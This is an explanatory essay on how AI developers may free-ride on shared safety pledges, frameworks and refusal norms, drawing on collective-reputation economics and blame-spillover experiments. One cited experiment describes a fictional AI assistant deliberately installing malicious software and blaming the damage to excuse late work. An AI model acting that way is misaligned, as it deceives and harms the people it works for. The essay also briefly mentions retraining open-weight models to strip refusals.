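# Free-riding on shared safety labels and refusal norms among AI developers

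## Safety labels, refusal norms and what it means to free-ride on them

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on AI safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The six signatures look alike on the accord, but in July a panel of seven experts had given five of the companies grades ranging from C+ for Anthropic to F for xAI in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The panel did not grade Nvidia.

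A developer free-rides on a shared safety label when it benefits from the label but does less than the other developers using it to make it credible. This is possible when outsiders cannot tell careful developers, which spend or give up a good deal to make their systems safe, from lax ones. Economists developed much of the theory for other industries, notably for voluntary environmental programs, and its application to AI is recent.

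### Labels, norms and the people who rely on them

A safety label is any sign that several developers may use and that outsiders read as evidence of safety. Examples include a signature on a joint pledge, a certificate from an outside auditor and membership of an industry safety body. A phrase can also be a safety label. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each published a "safety framework", a document that sets out which dangers the company watches for in its models and how it will respond to them. All five use the same term, but the Future of Life Institute's panel gave their frameworks grades ranging from B- to D.

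A refusal norm is the shared practice of having AI systems decline certain kinds of request, along with the public's expectation that they will. The clearest example is refusing to help make a biological weapon; another is refusing to help write malware. No developer formally agrees to a refusal norm, but a parent who lets a child use an unfamiliar chatbot may assume that it refuses the same requests as better-known chatbots.

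These signs reach institutions as well as users. A hospital or bank choosing a model may put "has a safety framework" on a checklist without reading the framework, and an insurer could do much the same when it prices a policy. Regulators and legislators read labels too, and they can offer rewards that customers cannot. Coglianese and Nash describe how companies in the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's Performance Track program got low priority for routine inspections. For AI developers, the reward may be that no law is passed. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the White House accord left open whether its voluntary steps should later become binding.

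### What a free rider takes

A public good, such as clean air, is open to everyone and does not run out with use. A club good, such as a theatre performance, does not run out either, but its provider can exclude people who don't pay. Pledges and certificates are club goods, since whoever runs them can in principle turn a company away. The phrase "safety framework" is closer to a public good, and so is the general belief that chatbots refuse dangerous requests. This difference affects which remedies are available, because whoever runs a pledge can expel a company from it, but nobody can stop a company from using the phrase.

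Van't Veld and Kotchen (2011), in *Green clubs*, modeled voluntary environmental programs as clubs of this kind. The program can limit the reputational benefit to member firms, but it can't exclude anyone from the benefits of a cleaner environment. Prakash and Potoski, in *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, described the bargain from the firm's side. The firm takes on the costs of membership in return for the club's brand reputation. A free rider gets the reputation but skimps on the costs. Both works concern pollution, but the bargain applies fairly well to an AI pledge.

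Skimping on safety goes unnoticed because of information asymmetry. A developer knows roughly how hard it tested a model, and its customers mostly don't. Safety is also in large part a credence good, one whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. A programmer finds out within days whether a model writes decent code, but could use it for a year and learn almost nothing about whether it would help a stranger plan an attack. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) compares AI customers to people who depend on aviation software and cannot evaluate it. The paper notes that customers could wait and see which systems fail, but that this is a poor plan if a failure might be catastrophic.

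### A test for free-riding

A developer free-rides on a label or a norm when four things hold together:

1. Several developers share the sign.
2. The audience cannot tell the bearers apart by how careful they are.
3. The developer gains from the care that others take.
4. It contributes less than they do to what makes the sign believable.

A developer can free-ride without intending to. The second condition depends on the audience. An expert reviewer may see a wide gap between two companies that a school administrator buying chatbot licenses cannot see, so a developer can free-ride with one audience and not with another. The third is the hardest to establish, because it requires knowing whether people would have trusted this developer less if its peers had been lax. The fourth depends on more than how much a developer spends. A start-up with a small, weak model can spend a hundredth of what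 Google spends on safety and still do its share, if the model is dangerous in only a hundredth of the ways.

The test gives only half an answer for the White House accord. Six companies share the label, and the Future of Life Institute's grades suggest that they take unequal care. But the grades average the judgments of seven reviewers working from public material and company surveys, and a company's conduct may be better or worse than those sources suggest. The grades also don't measure whether anyone trusts xAI more because Anthropic signed the same accord.

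The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* lists three features that tempt people to free-ride. Each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, a member tends to lose more by contributing than it gains, and one member's choice has little effect on the choices of the rest. The third feature fits the AI industry badly. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbors can agree to drain a meadow, since each sees that the project will fail if he shirks, while a thousand people cannot. Six companies that watch one another closely are more like the two neighbors. If a leading developer dropped its safeguards, its rivals might well drop theirs, leaving it little to free-ride on. The temptation should therefore be stronger for a small developer whose conduct nobody follows.

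Other kinds of bad conduct resemble free-riding but fail the test. A lax developer that uses no shared sign and that nobody trusts may do plenty of harm, but it does not benefit from other developers' reputations. False advertising requires an untrue statement, which a free rider need not make, because its signature on the pledge is genuine. A signer that claims to have run tests it never ran does both. Price undercutting means selling for less, sometimes by saving on safety. It is also free-riding if buyers choose the cheaper model because the label persuades them that it is as safe as the expensive one, but not if they know about the savings and accept the risk.

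A race to cut corners is harder to separate from free-riding. Each developer in such a race trims its safety work to reach the market sooner, and the pressure to do so can exist even when everyone can see how careful everyone else is. Free-riding, by contrast, depends on differences in care being hidden and on some developers being careful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes free riding from non-production, where everyone holds back and the good is never produced. A race that continues until every developer using a label is lax ends in non-production, because the label becomes worthless to all of them once outsiders notice.

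### Four hard cases

A lax developer that signs no safety pledge cannot free-ride on one, because it does not display the pledge's label. It may still free-ride on a refusal norm or on general trust in AI products if its users assume that all chatbots behave roughly like the ones they know. Whether it is free-riding therefore depends on which of these its users rely on.

A developer that meets only a label's minimum requirements is harder to judge. Suppose a certificate requires one outside test before release, but most holders run ten, and buyers have come to assume that certified models are very thoroughly tested. A developer that runs one test keeps every promise it made, but it also benefits from the nine extra tests that other companies paid for, so it mildly free-rides under the four conditions. It would be odd to blame the developer much, and it makes more sense to criticize the certificate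 for leading people to believe more than it requires. If buyers understood that the certificate meant one test, the developer would gain nothing from the extra nine, and the third condition would fail.

Some developers adopt a safety label first and do the work it implies later. Such a company free-rides from the day it starts to benefit from the label until the day it does its share. A company that pledges to have controls in place by next year, however, has not broken its promise by lacking them today. It free-rides in the meantime only if outsiders already treat it as though the controls were running. During that period, outsiders cannot easily tell a company that intends to catch up from one that never will, and users of its systems face the same risk either way.

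The last case involves an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter it. If a third party retrains the model until it stops refusing, then distributes it under the original name to people who expect the original's refusals, the third party is the free rider. If it instead advertises the altered model as uncensored, it has given up the sign and can be faulted for low safety but not for free-riding. The original developer is harder to classify because it did build the refusals. But suppose it takes credit for them with regulators while knowing that a hobbyist can remove them in an afternoon, and its peers have put real work into making their safeguards hard to remove. It then contributes less than they do to the expectation that AI systems refuse, and it meets the fourth condition.

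### Responsible development as a collective action problem

The idea that AI companies might all want safe development and still fail to deliver it owes much to a 2019 paper that Askell and colleagues wrote at OpenAI. This is a collective action problem, a situation in which everyone would do better if all cooperated, yet each expects to do better by holding back. Askell and colleagues define cooperation as keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety. Companies that do so can still compete over everything else.

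Their argument starts from the usual reasons companies make safe products: customers pay more for them, courts award damages when products fail, and regulators set rules. Each reason is weaker for AI. Customers, and to a degree companies and regulators, know little about the risks because neural networks are hard to interpret. Many of the harms also fall on people who never bought the product. Competition weakens safety further. If being first brings an advantage, a company can get ahead by cutting its safety work, and its rivals then cut theirs to keep up. They end up in much the same positions as before, with riskier systems. The authors asked why drug companies, which also value speed, have not raced to the bottom in this way. Their most plausible answer was that regulation, liability and market pressure already make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products, which raises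 the minimum level of safety that competition could push them to.

They put the choice into a small table. The letters are payoffs to the first developer:

| | The other developer is careful | The other developer is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **First developer is careful** | a | b |
| **First developer is lax** | c | d |

If *p* is the probability, in the first developer's eyes, that the other will be careful, then being careful is rational when

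p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Suppose, for illustration, that a = 4, b = 0, c = 5 and d = 2. The left side is then 4p and the right side is 3p + 2, so no probability is high enough, and the developer is lax whatever it expects of its rival. If a liability law cuts c, the payoff from exploiting a careful rival, from 5 to 3, care becomes rational once p exceeds two-thirds. If the companies also realize that mutual laxity is worse for them than they had thought, so that d falls from 2 to 1, p only has to exceed one-half.

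Askell and colleagues drew five factors that favor cooperation from the inequality, one for each term: high trust (p), a large shared gain when everyone is careful (a), a small loss when the other side does not reciprocate (b), little advantage in exploiting a careful rival (c), and a large shared loss when everyone is lax (d). They recommended correcting mistaken beliefs about how much companies' interests conflict, doing joint safety research, being more open to oversight, and tying rewards or penalties to high standards.

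The paper acknowledges several simplifications in its model. The race depends on at least a moderate advantage to moving first, although late entrants sometimes do better. The model treats companies as pure profit-seekers, a worst case that the paper does not consider plausible. It also has only a single round of play, which makes cooperation look harder than it is among companies that interact repeatedly. The simplification that matters most for safety labels is the assumption that each company perfectly understands what the other does and says. The paper concedes that, in practice, it may be unclear whether a company is keeping to an agreement at all.

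In this model, a lax developer wins by being faster, without relying on trust that others have earned. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the paper for general readers, deals more directly with labels. It describes a hypothetical company that sells drone software with a popular "interpretability" feature, whose explanations reassure users more than they inform them. Regulators lack the expertise to notice, and rivals rush out systems that are "interpretable" in the same superficial way, until there is a catastrophe. The summary also lists damage to public trust in the whole industry as a shared loss that should push companies to cooperate. American nuclear operators did cooperate after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, when they created and paid for a private body to evaluate their plants. However, a shared loss can have the opposite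 effect on one lax developer deciding alone. If a scandal harms six companies equally, the company that caused it bears only a sixth of the damage, and economists' models of collective reputation build on this kind of calculation.

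## How a shared reputation weakens the incentive to be careful

A company that bears only a sixth of the damage from its own scandal also gets only a sixth of the reputational benefit from its own care. Economists call this a problem of collective reputation, which is what outsiders believe about a group's members based on the group's past conduct. Individual reputation is based on a member's own past conduct. The main models concern corrupt officials, apple growers and wine producers. In most of them, sharing a reputation makes members less careful, but in a few it has the opposite effect. The AI industry fits some of the models' assumptions much better than others.

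### Why distrust can outlast its cause

*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993 working paper; published in a journal in 1996) was the first formal treatment of the idea. Its leading example is corruption. In each period, every member of a large group meets a new partner, who can trust the member with a valuable job or offer a lesser one in which cheating does less harm. Honest members never cheat, dishonest members always do, and the rest, the opportunists, cheat when it is in their interest. A member who cheats gains immediately, but later partners may find out and offer only the lesser job.

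If a member of a group has cheated, its partners learn of it with some probability, and otherwise they see a clean record. A clean record may therefore belong to an honest member or an uncaught cheat, so partners have to rely on what they know about the group. A hospital buying an AI model has a similar problem. It might let a model it trusts work on patient records and limit one it doubts to drafting newsletters, but a developer with no known failures may be careful or just lucky.

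Suppose that 30 percent of members are honest, 10 percent are dishonest and 60 percent are opportunists. Partners detect a member's past cheating half the time, and newcomers replace a tenth of the members in each period. By Tirole's formulas, 94 percent of members with clean records will act honestly if the opportunists behave well, but only 44 percent will if the opportunists cheat. A partner who wants to be at least 65 percent sure of honest treatment will therefore trust a clean record in the first case and disregard it in the second. Both situations can persist. When partners reward clean records, opportunists have a reason to keep theirs, provided the gain from cheating is not too large. Opportunists gain nothing from honesty if partners disregard clean records, so they cheat, which justifies the partners' distrust.

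One bad period can move a group from trust to distrust permanently. Tirole supposes that the gain from cheating is briefly so large that everyone cheats. Those members keep cheating after the gain returns to normal, because their records are already stained and, in this version of the model, further offenses don't make exposure more likely. Members who join later have done nothing wrong, but partners cannot tell them from older members whose offenses have stayed hidden. With the same numbers as before, partners would be right to disregard a clean record for three periods, even if every opportunist who joined after the bad period behaved perfectly. Newcomers would therefore have to stay honest for three periods without reward before partners might trust them. If they are impatient enough to cheat instead, the share of stained members never falls, and each new generation faces the same wait.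 A one-period crackdown may not help, since cheating can resume as soon as it ends. Tirole presents this as an example, not a general result.

In the AI industry, a bad period might be a rush in which several developers release unsafe products to win a market. Hospitals could then ignore the clean record of a start-up founded two years later, which would leave it little reason to pay for keeping that record clean.

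Tirole stresses that collective reputation exists only because outsiders observe individual conduct imperfectly. If they saw nothing of a member's past, no member would have a reason to protect the group's name, since its own lapses would never affect how it was treated. If they saw everything, they would judge each member on its record and learn nothing more from the group's name. In his model, the trusting outcome is impossible when partners are very badly informed, and the distrustful outcome is impossible when they are very well informed. The same reasoning applies to a safety pledge. Nobody would need to consult the pledge if outsiders could see exactly how careful each signer was, and a signer in a large group would gain nothing by honoring it if they could see nothing at all. Both the pledge's usefulness and the incentive to honor it therefore depend heavily on traceability, which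 is how far outsiders can attribute good or bad conduct to the developer responsible.

### Six firms with one good name

Tirole's group is so large that no single member can change its reputation. The leading AI developers are few, and Winfree and McCluskey, in *Collective Reputation and Quality* (2005), studied groups small enough for each member to count. In their model, a fixed number of identical firms sell a product under a shared name. Buyers cannot trace quality to any one firm, so they pay all of them the same price, which depends on the group's reputation. With "care" standing in for quality, the model has these parts:

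- *N* is the number of firms.
- *q* is one firm's care, which costs more the more of it the firm takes.
- *R* is the group's reputation, which sets the price.
- *s* is the speed at which buyers learn.
- *r* is the interest rate at which firms discount future income.

Reputation moves toward the group's average care:

change in R per year = s × (average care − R).

Now suppose that one firm takes a little more care for a short time while the others carry on as before. For each extra unit of care, the average rises by 1/N, and reputation rises at the rate s/N. The gain then fades at the rate s, as newer impressions replace older ones, and the firm discounts what remains at the rate r. Adding up the gain over all future years therefore means dividing it by r + s. The firm keeps adding care until the last unit costs as much as it brings in:

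marginal cost of care = marginal value of reputation × s / (N × (r + s)).

Each firm pays the full cost of its own care but shares the benefit with everyone else in the group, which is why N appears in the denominator.

Suppose the price equals R, care costs q²/2, r is 0.1 and s is 0.4. The marginal cost of care is then q and the marginal value of reputation is 1, so each of N firms chooses care of 0.8/N. A firm on its own chooses 0.8, two firms choose 0.4 each, and six firms choose 0.13 each. Each of the six earns 0.12 after paying for care, but would earn 0.48 if all six chose 0.8. If only one firm moved to 0.8, it would spend 0.32 on care and raise the price only to 0.24, so it would lose money.

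Traceability restores much of the incentive. Suppose that half of a firm's price depends on its own reputation and half on the group's, and that buyers learn about both at the same speed. The firm's own care then counts in full toward one half and by a sixth toward the other, which makes 0.58 in all. Each of the six firms chooses care of 0.58 × 0.8, or about 0.47. Making half of reputation traceable thus recovers half of the care that pooling had destroyed. (Pooling means that outsiders treat firms with different levels of care alike because they cannot tell them apart.)

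Winfree and McCluskey had Washington State's apple growers in mind. The "Washington Apple" sticker shows where an apple grew but does not certify its taste. Large packing houses such as Stemilt Growers add their own stickers, which make their apples traceable. Smaller producers without their own stickers can spend less on quality and still benefit from the state's reputation. An earlier study by Quagrainie, McCluskey and Loureiro, using market data from 1996 to 1999, found that the Washington name still raised prices but was losing its value. Free-riding would explain the decline, but so might the grading system, which rewarded color, shape and size and gave even growers who weren't free-riding little reason to improve taste.

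The apple industry also lobbied for a state law against selling the previous year's crop as fresh after October 1. One packing house, Evans Fruit Company, challenged the law in court and won in 2002. Keeping old apples off the shelves would have benefited the industry, but not a firm that still had a large stock of them to sell.

### What a lax developer gains from careful ones

In the model just described, every firm is equally tempted and ends up equally lax. Free-riding on a safety label is easier to see when some developers are careful for their own reasons, such as the convictions of their founders or staff. Suppose five AI developers have care of 0.8 and a sixth has care of 0.2, with the same prices and costs as before. If outsiders pool them, they value all six at the average of 0.7.

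| | Cost of care | Value when pooled | Net when pooled | Value when judged singly | Net when judged singly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Each careful developer** | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| **The lax developer** | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Pooling raises the lax developer's net income from 0.18 to 0.68. This gain of 0.50 equals the combined loss of the five careful developers, who lose 0.10 each. The money shifts through the buyers, who pay 0.70 whether they get the lax developer's product, worth 0.20, or a careful developer's, worth 0.80. In practice, the lax developer's customers would probably also use its system in places where they should not.

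The loss of 0.10 is small enough for a careful developer to overlook or accept. A stronger reason to resent the arrangement is that it could earn more by being lax itself. If one of the five careful developers cut its care to 0.2, the average would fall to 0.6, but that developer would net 0.58 instead of 0.38. With one free rider already in the group, the other five may therefore not all stay careful for long.

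Partial traceability also changes this comparison. If half of each developer's value depends on its own conduct, outsiders value the lax developer at 0.45 and the careful ones at 0.75. After the cost of care, all six net 0.43. In this example, careful developers earn more than the lax one only if more than half of reputation is traceable. That threshold depends on the invented numbers, but the example shows that care can be worthwhile even when outsiders are imperfectly informed.

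### When a shared reputation raises quality

Some economists have found conditions under which a shared name makes firms try harder. *The Benefit of Collective Reputation* (Neeman, Öry and Yu, 2017) attributes this to the fact that a firm with an excellent reputation can put in less effort without losing much. The model has two firms, each either competent or incompetent. Only a competent firm can improve its product by investing in it. Buyers cannot see the investment, but they remember how the last two products turned out.

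Suppose that only a competent firm that invests can make a good product, that such a firm succeeds nine times in ten, and that buyers start out 80 percent sure that each firm is competent. If a firm sells under its own name, one good product proves its competence. Until buyers forget that product, another good one cannot improve their opinion, so the firm has less reason to invest. If two firms share a name, buyers do not know which of them made the good product. A second good product leaves buyers 94 percent sure that the firm they are dealing with is competent, while a bad one leaves them only 71 percent sure, so each firm still has a reason to invest.

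Free-riding works against this benefit, since each firm can also count on the other to maintain the shared name later. Neeman and colleagues found that the benefit outweighs free-riding when firms care mostly about the near future and buyers already think well of them. It can also do so when firms are patient, if competent firms that invest almost always succeed. As the number of firms grows beyond two, firms must be increasingly impatient for the benefit to outweigh free-riding, because buyers learn less from any single firm's results.

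For AI safety, however, outsiders usually learn more from a failure than from a success. A chatbot that refuses to help someone make a pathogen attracts no attention, while one that helps may be in the news for weeks. Neeman and colleagues also considered a market in which a competent firm that invests never fails, so one bad product exposes a firm as incompetent. In that market, buyers' initial opinions have the opposite effect. A shared name strengthens incentives if buyers start with a low opinion of the firms, because a firm that has failed under its own name may give up. If buyers start with a high opinion, individual names give stronger incentives. The model therefore offers little support for pooling the reputations of AI developers that the public already trusts.

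The kind of news that reaches buyers matters even more in *Collective Quality* (Fleckinger, Mimra and Zago, 2024). The paper models a very large number of producers, whose cost of making a high-quality product ranges from 0 to 1. Buyers value high quality at 1 and low quality at 0. Experts sometimes identify a high-quality product, which then sells for 1, but they never expose a bad one. All other products sell at a price equal to their shared reputation. A producer's reward for quality is therefore the chance that experts notice it, multiplied by the increase in price when they do. A good reputation makes that increase smaller, which weakens the incentive to produce high quality.

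Low-cost producers have high reputations when buyers know each producer individually, and they put in slightly less effort as a result. If buyers instead pool all producers, free riders lower the price of unidentified products, so efficient producers gain more from having an expert identify their products as high quality. If costs are spread evenly and experts spot two-thirds of the high-quality products, half of all products are of high quality under pooling, compared with 45 percent when buyers judge each producer individually. Pooling also shifts the work to the producers with the lowest costs. The value of the products minus the cost of making them averages 0.375 per producer under pooling and 0.333 without it.

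But the group is unlikely to last. A producer whose costs are close to zero nets about 1 under its own name and only 0.75 in the group, so the best members leave first. Fleckinger and colleagues show that suitable fees and bonuses could keep them in. Without these, the group breaks up, even when staying together would make its members better off on average. An AI developer that spends heavily on safety would have the same incentive to build its own reputation and avoid comparison with the industry as a whole.

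Fleckinger and colleagues also consider experts who expose only bad products, as in Tirole's model. A good reputation then strengthens the incentive to be careful because a producer has more to lose. With the same numbers, pooling still leads half of the producers to make high-quality products, while as many as two-thirds may do so if buyers judge each producer singly. Pooling can also protect a group from a much worse outcome, because a producer that is judged singly and expected to be bad earns nothing by being good. When experts reveal only good products, pooling raises the share of high-quality producers from 45 to 50 percent. When they reveal good and bad products equally often, pooling has no effect on incentives.

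News about AI safety is probably closest to the case in which only failures become public, although outside testers move it toward the neutral case by publishing both good and bad results. That makes Tirole's version a better guide to AI than the version in which free-riding helps.

A shared name can also help when one company affects every product sold under it. *Collective Brand Reputation* (Nocke and Strausz, 2022) analyzes businesses such as restaurant franchises, where a head office influences quality at every outlet and a local manager influences it at only one. Sharing a name helps discipline the head office, because results at every outlet reflect its work, but it weakens the discipline on local managers, who free-ride on one another. If there are only local managers, separate names work better. AI developers that sign the same pledge resemble a chain of outlets with no head office.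 A company whose model runs inside dozens of other firms' chatbots is more like the head office, because poor results across many of those products would point back to it.

Members of a group may also know more about one another than their customers do. *Collective reputation, social norms, and participation*, by Saak (2012), found that firms can earn more by sharing a reputation if they observe their neighbors' efforts, because sharing lowers the cost of keeping customers' trust. The best group size grows as members learn more about one another and as customers get more precise information. AI developers can test one another's public models, but they know much less about how a rival guards its unreleased models.

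### How well the models fit AI developers

Developers have more reason to be careful when outsiders judge them as part of a smaller group. There are fewer AI developers than apple growers, which should make free-riding less severe, but if a parent has an opinion of "chatbots" in general, the group includes every company that puts its own name on one. In the example where price equals reputation, six developers under one name each choose care of 0.13. If outsiders learned to distinguish two groups of three, each developer would choose 0.27.

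*Markets with Untraceable Goods of Unknown Quality* (McQuade, Salant and Winfree, 2009) finds the same effect in international trade. Quality and profits rise when shoppers can see which country a product comes from, even if they cannot identify the producer. Countries with more exporting firms sell goods of lower quality. By the same logic, labels that distinguish, say, American from Chinese models would help somewhat, but less than labels that identify each developer.

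AI developers also differ greatly in size, whereas Winfree and McCluskey assumed identical firms. In the model of McQuade and colleagues, a firm's weight in the shared reputation is its share of total sales. If market shares replace 1/N in the earlier example, a developer with 40 percent of the market would choose care of 0.32, while one with 2 percent would choose only 0.016. Small developers are the most tempted to free-ride because they have the least to lose from a bad collective reputation. Traceability also matters far more to the small developer. If half of reputation is traceable, its chosen care rises from 0.016 to 0.41, while the large developer's rises from 0.32 to 0.56.

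These figures are based on the assumption that the cost of care grows with sales. Much safety work on an AI model is closer to a fixed cost, because a developer has to test the model for dangerous abilities whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million. That gives small developers a further reason to skimp. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews economic research suggesting that competition reduces this kind of safety spending, since each firm has fewer sales to spread the cost over. It also reports that reputation becomes less effective as competition increases, whether or not firms share a reputation.

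The assumption that buyers cannot tell who made the product fits AI worst. Most people who use ChatGPT or Claude know its name, and many know who makes it. If either chatbot does something alarming, reporters will usually name the company. Whether people then hold only that company responsible is a separate question for survey and market evidence. But models that assume buyers cannot identify the maker clearly exaggerate the problem for the best-known developers. They fit better for an obscure company whose chatbot people trust because it looks like the others.

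Even a famous developer may escape blame when other companies build products on its model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modeled a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing companies. A travel agency, for example, might use it for a customer-service chatbot that gives a customer bad legal advice. Tsoy assumes, rather than shows, that such errors do not directly harm the provider's reputation, because it does not fully control how the companies train and deploy the model. The provider still has some reason to make its model safer, since companies will pay more for a safer one, but it may invest too little because it does not receive the full benefit. The analysis covers everyday errors, not catastrophes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says more generally that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms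 are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

Delay weakens the incentive to be careful even for a developer that outsiders judge entirely on its own conduct. In the earlier example, buyers learn fairly quickly, with s at 0.4. Safety is hard to judge even after months of use, so the true speed may be much lower. If s were 0.02, a single developer with no one to free-ride on would choose care of 0.17 instead of 0.8. A company racing for market share may also discount the future heavily, which would reduce its care in the same way. The example also has price rising one for one with a reputation for safety. Someone choosing a coding assistant may care mostly about how well it codes, and if buyers valued a safe reputation only a fifth as much, every developer would choose a fifth of the care. Under these conditions, a developer may be lax without free-riding on anyone, because care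 earns it so little.

Learning about each developer also takes time and money, and people may stop doing it once most products are safe. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models a population of AI developers and users, where users can rely on media reports about which products are safe. The reports help careful developers, so safe products spread. Once nearly all products are safe, users no longer need the reports and adopt every product on trust. Unsafe development then becomes profitable again, until users need the reports again and the cycle restarts. As in Tirole's model, the outcome depends on the starting point. The reports failed to establish safe development in some cases where most developers and users began by not cooperating.

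Some consequences of a developer's bad conduct fall on the whole industry, even if everyone knows who was responsible. A legislature that loses confidence in AI developers is likely to pass a law that binds all of them, including those it still trusts. If lawmakers leave developers alone, all of them benefit. A developer's reputation with customers may be mostly its own, but the industry shares much of the political benefit of a good reputation.

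Trout argues that this shared exposure is greatest for rare disasters. He expects the market to deal better with smaller accidents that affect a developer's own customers, since those customers can demand guarantees and insurers have begun to sell cover for them. His main comparison for disasters is nuclear power. After Three Mile Island and the 2011 Fukushima accident, the public and regulators turned against other operators' plants as well, even though everyone knew which plant had failed. Japan shut down nearly all of its reactors for several years after Fukushima.

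Companies that know they share a reputation may hide problems as well as fix them. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the plant's manufacturer, embarrassing facts about both companies began to come out. Other nuclear operators pressed them to settle, and the case ended abruptly. The industry later improved its safety record, but the settlement protected its reputation by keeping the public less informed.

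In Trout's view, AI developers face the same free-rider problem. A careless company also cannot lose more than it is worth. He adds that a disaster could happen without free-riding. Even if every developer wanted only the public good, the chance that one would misjudge a risk and release something dangerous would grow with the number of developers acting separately. No AI accident on the scale of Three Mile Island had occurred when Trout wrote in December 2025, so he had to rely on other industries to predict how widely the blame would spread.

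## Whether people judge AI developers singly or as a group

A developer can free-ride on a shared reputation only if people judge developers as a group, which they can do even when they know the companies' names. A parent who reads that a chatbot gave a child dangerous advice may know which company made it and still remove every chatbot from the family computer. Psychologists have tested how far one AI's misconduct changes opinions of other AIs, and management researchers have measured how one company's accident affects its rivals' share prices. Two events of 2026, a scandal over images made with xAI's chatbot Grok and a public statement against Anthropic, are evidence against this grouping, since critics in both cases mostly singled out one developer.

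### One AI's misconduct and opinions of the rest

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reports two online experiments with American participants. In the first, 720 people read about an office assistant, which was a chatbot in about half of the stories and a human in the rest. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software so that it could blame the damage for its late work, and the disruption got its coworkers into trouble. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and nothing went wrong. Participants then rated how likely the assistant, and assistants of its kind in general, were to do various wrong things. The second experiment, with 684 people, named the assistant Ezal and asked about all AIs and all humans instead of assistants. The table gives the average ratings from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning a worse opinion.

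| | After the neutral act | After the harmful act | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The chatbot assistant** | 2.63 | 4.53 | 1.90 |
| **Chatbot assistants in general** | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| **The human assistant** | 2.67 | 5.30 | 2.63 |
| **Human assistants in general** | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| **Ezal, an AI** | 2.38 | 5.17 | 2.79 |
| **AIs in general** | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| **Ezal, a human** | 2.70 | 5.58 | 2.88 |
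| **Humans in general** | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

When one chatbot misbehaved, opinions of all chatbot assistants worsened by 63 percent as much as opinions of the chatbot itself. In the second experiment, the figure for AIs in general was 39 percent. Blame therefore spread widely but was weaker for the broader group. It also spread from one human assistant to human assistants as a group, and the difference from chatbots was not statistically significant. But it did not spread to humanity as a whole, which is the double standard in the paper's title. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans, but did not test this. Humanity is an odd benchmark because everyone has met many humans. Another industry, such as airlines, would be a better comparison for AI developers.

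Participants in the second experiment became more suspicious of AIs in general, but their belief that AIs would act well fell by only 0.22 points.

These experiments test whether people judge AIs as a group, not whether they judge companies that way. The stories named no developer, so participants knew little about the offender except that it was an AI. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) came closer to the question by varying what people knew about who had built a system. It reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants in total. In one, 205 people read a news story about Arkansas cutting a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, others that a person had. They then rated how likely the algorithm or person doing the same job in Kentucky was to make mistakes. The average rating was 5.32 out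 of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. The gap was about the same in a nationally representative sample of 300 Americans who read a similar story, and among 202 people who worked or had trained in computing.

The main studies show that people generalize more from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms than from one person's failure to other people. They don't show how much trust an algorithm's failure destroys in total, because every group in them read about a failure.

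Participants pooled AI systems less when they learned that the systems came from different makers. In a study of 403 people, some read a note explaining that states hire different contractors and that the resulting algorithms have little in common. Their rating of the second state's algorithm was 4.64, compared with 5.28 among those who did not see the note. The 4.64 was statistically indistinguishable from the 4.45 that participants gave a human official after reading the same note. The note told readers outright that the algorithms would be hard to group together, which is a much stronger hint than a company logo. The result still suggests that people pool AI systems partly because they have not been told about the differences.

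Another study, with 299 people, compared the same kind of failure by an algorithm, a person and a brand. Participants rated the chance that another algorithm would fail at 5.14, another person at 4.46 and another brand at 4.21. They mostly attributed the brand's failure to human decisions, which is why Longoni and colleagues had predicted less spillover. If this explanation is right, an AI scandal spreads further when it looks like a fault of the technology than when it looks like a company's choice. For example, people would doubt all chatbots after one invents a court case, but would mostly doubt the company responsible if it removed a safety filter to attract users.

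Scandals also spread between brands, particularly when the brand at fault is typical of its category. Longoni and colleagues cite earlier research by Roehm and Tybout in which a scandal about Burger King's meat lowered opinions of Wendy's. By that reasoning, a failure by ChatGPT would hurt other developers more than a failure by a chatbot that few people have heard of. Neither set of experiments included questions about real AI companies. Researchers could test this directly by asking the same people how much they trust several named developers, before and after one of them has a scandal.

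### When one chemical company has an accident

In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) studied how investors reacted to 92 industrial accidents from 1980 to 2000. They followed the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations and, for each accident, compared a company's return over the next five days with the return predicted from the movement of the whole market.

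An accident that injured the average number of employees, about 3.5, cost the company responsible about 1.4 percent of its share price. Companies with a plant in the same narrow line of business lost 0.15 percent, about a tenth as much. If an employee died, the company responsible lost a further 2.6 percent and the others a further 0.83 percent. If more than ten rivals of similar size each lose a tenth as much as the company responsible, their combined loss is larger than that company's.

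These averages combine periods with very different losses. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost companies in the same line of business about 0.3 percent. In the years after it, the figure was 1.1 percent, even though Barnett and King left the Bhopal accident out of the data. The loss became negligible once the industry had started a shared safety program, Responsible Care, at the end of the decade. The disaster seems to have led investors to judge the companies more as a group, and the program seems to have reduced that tendency, or at least investors' worry.

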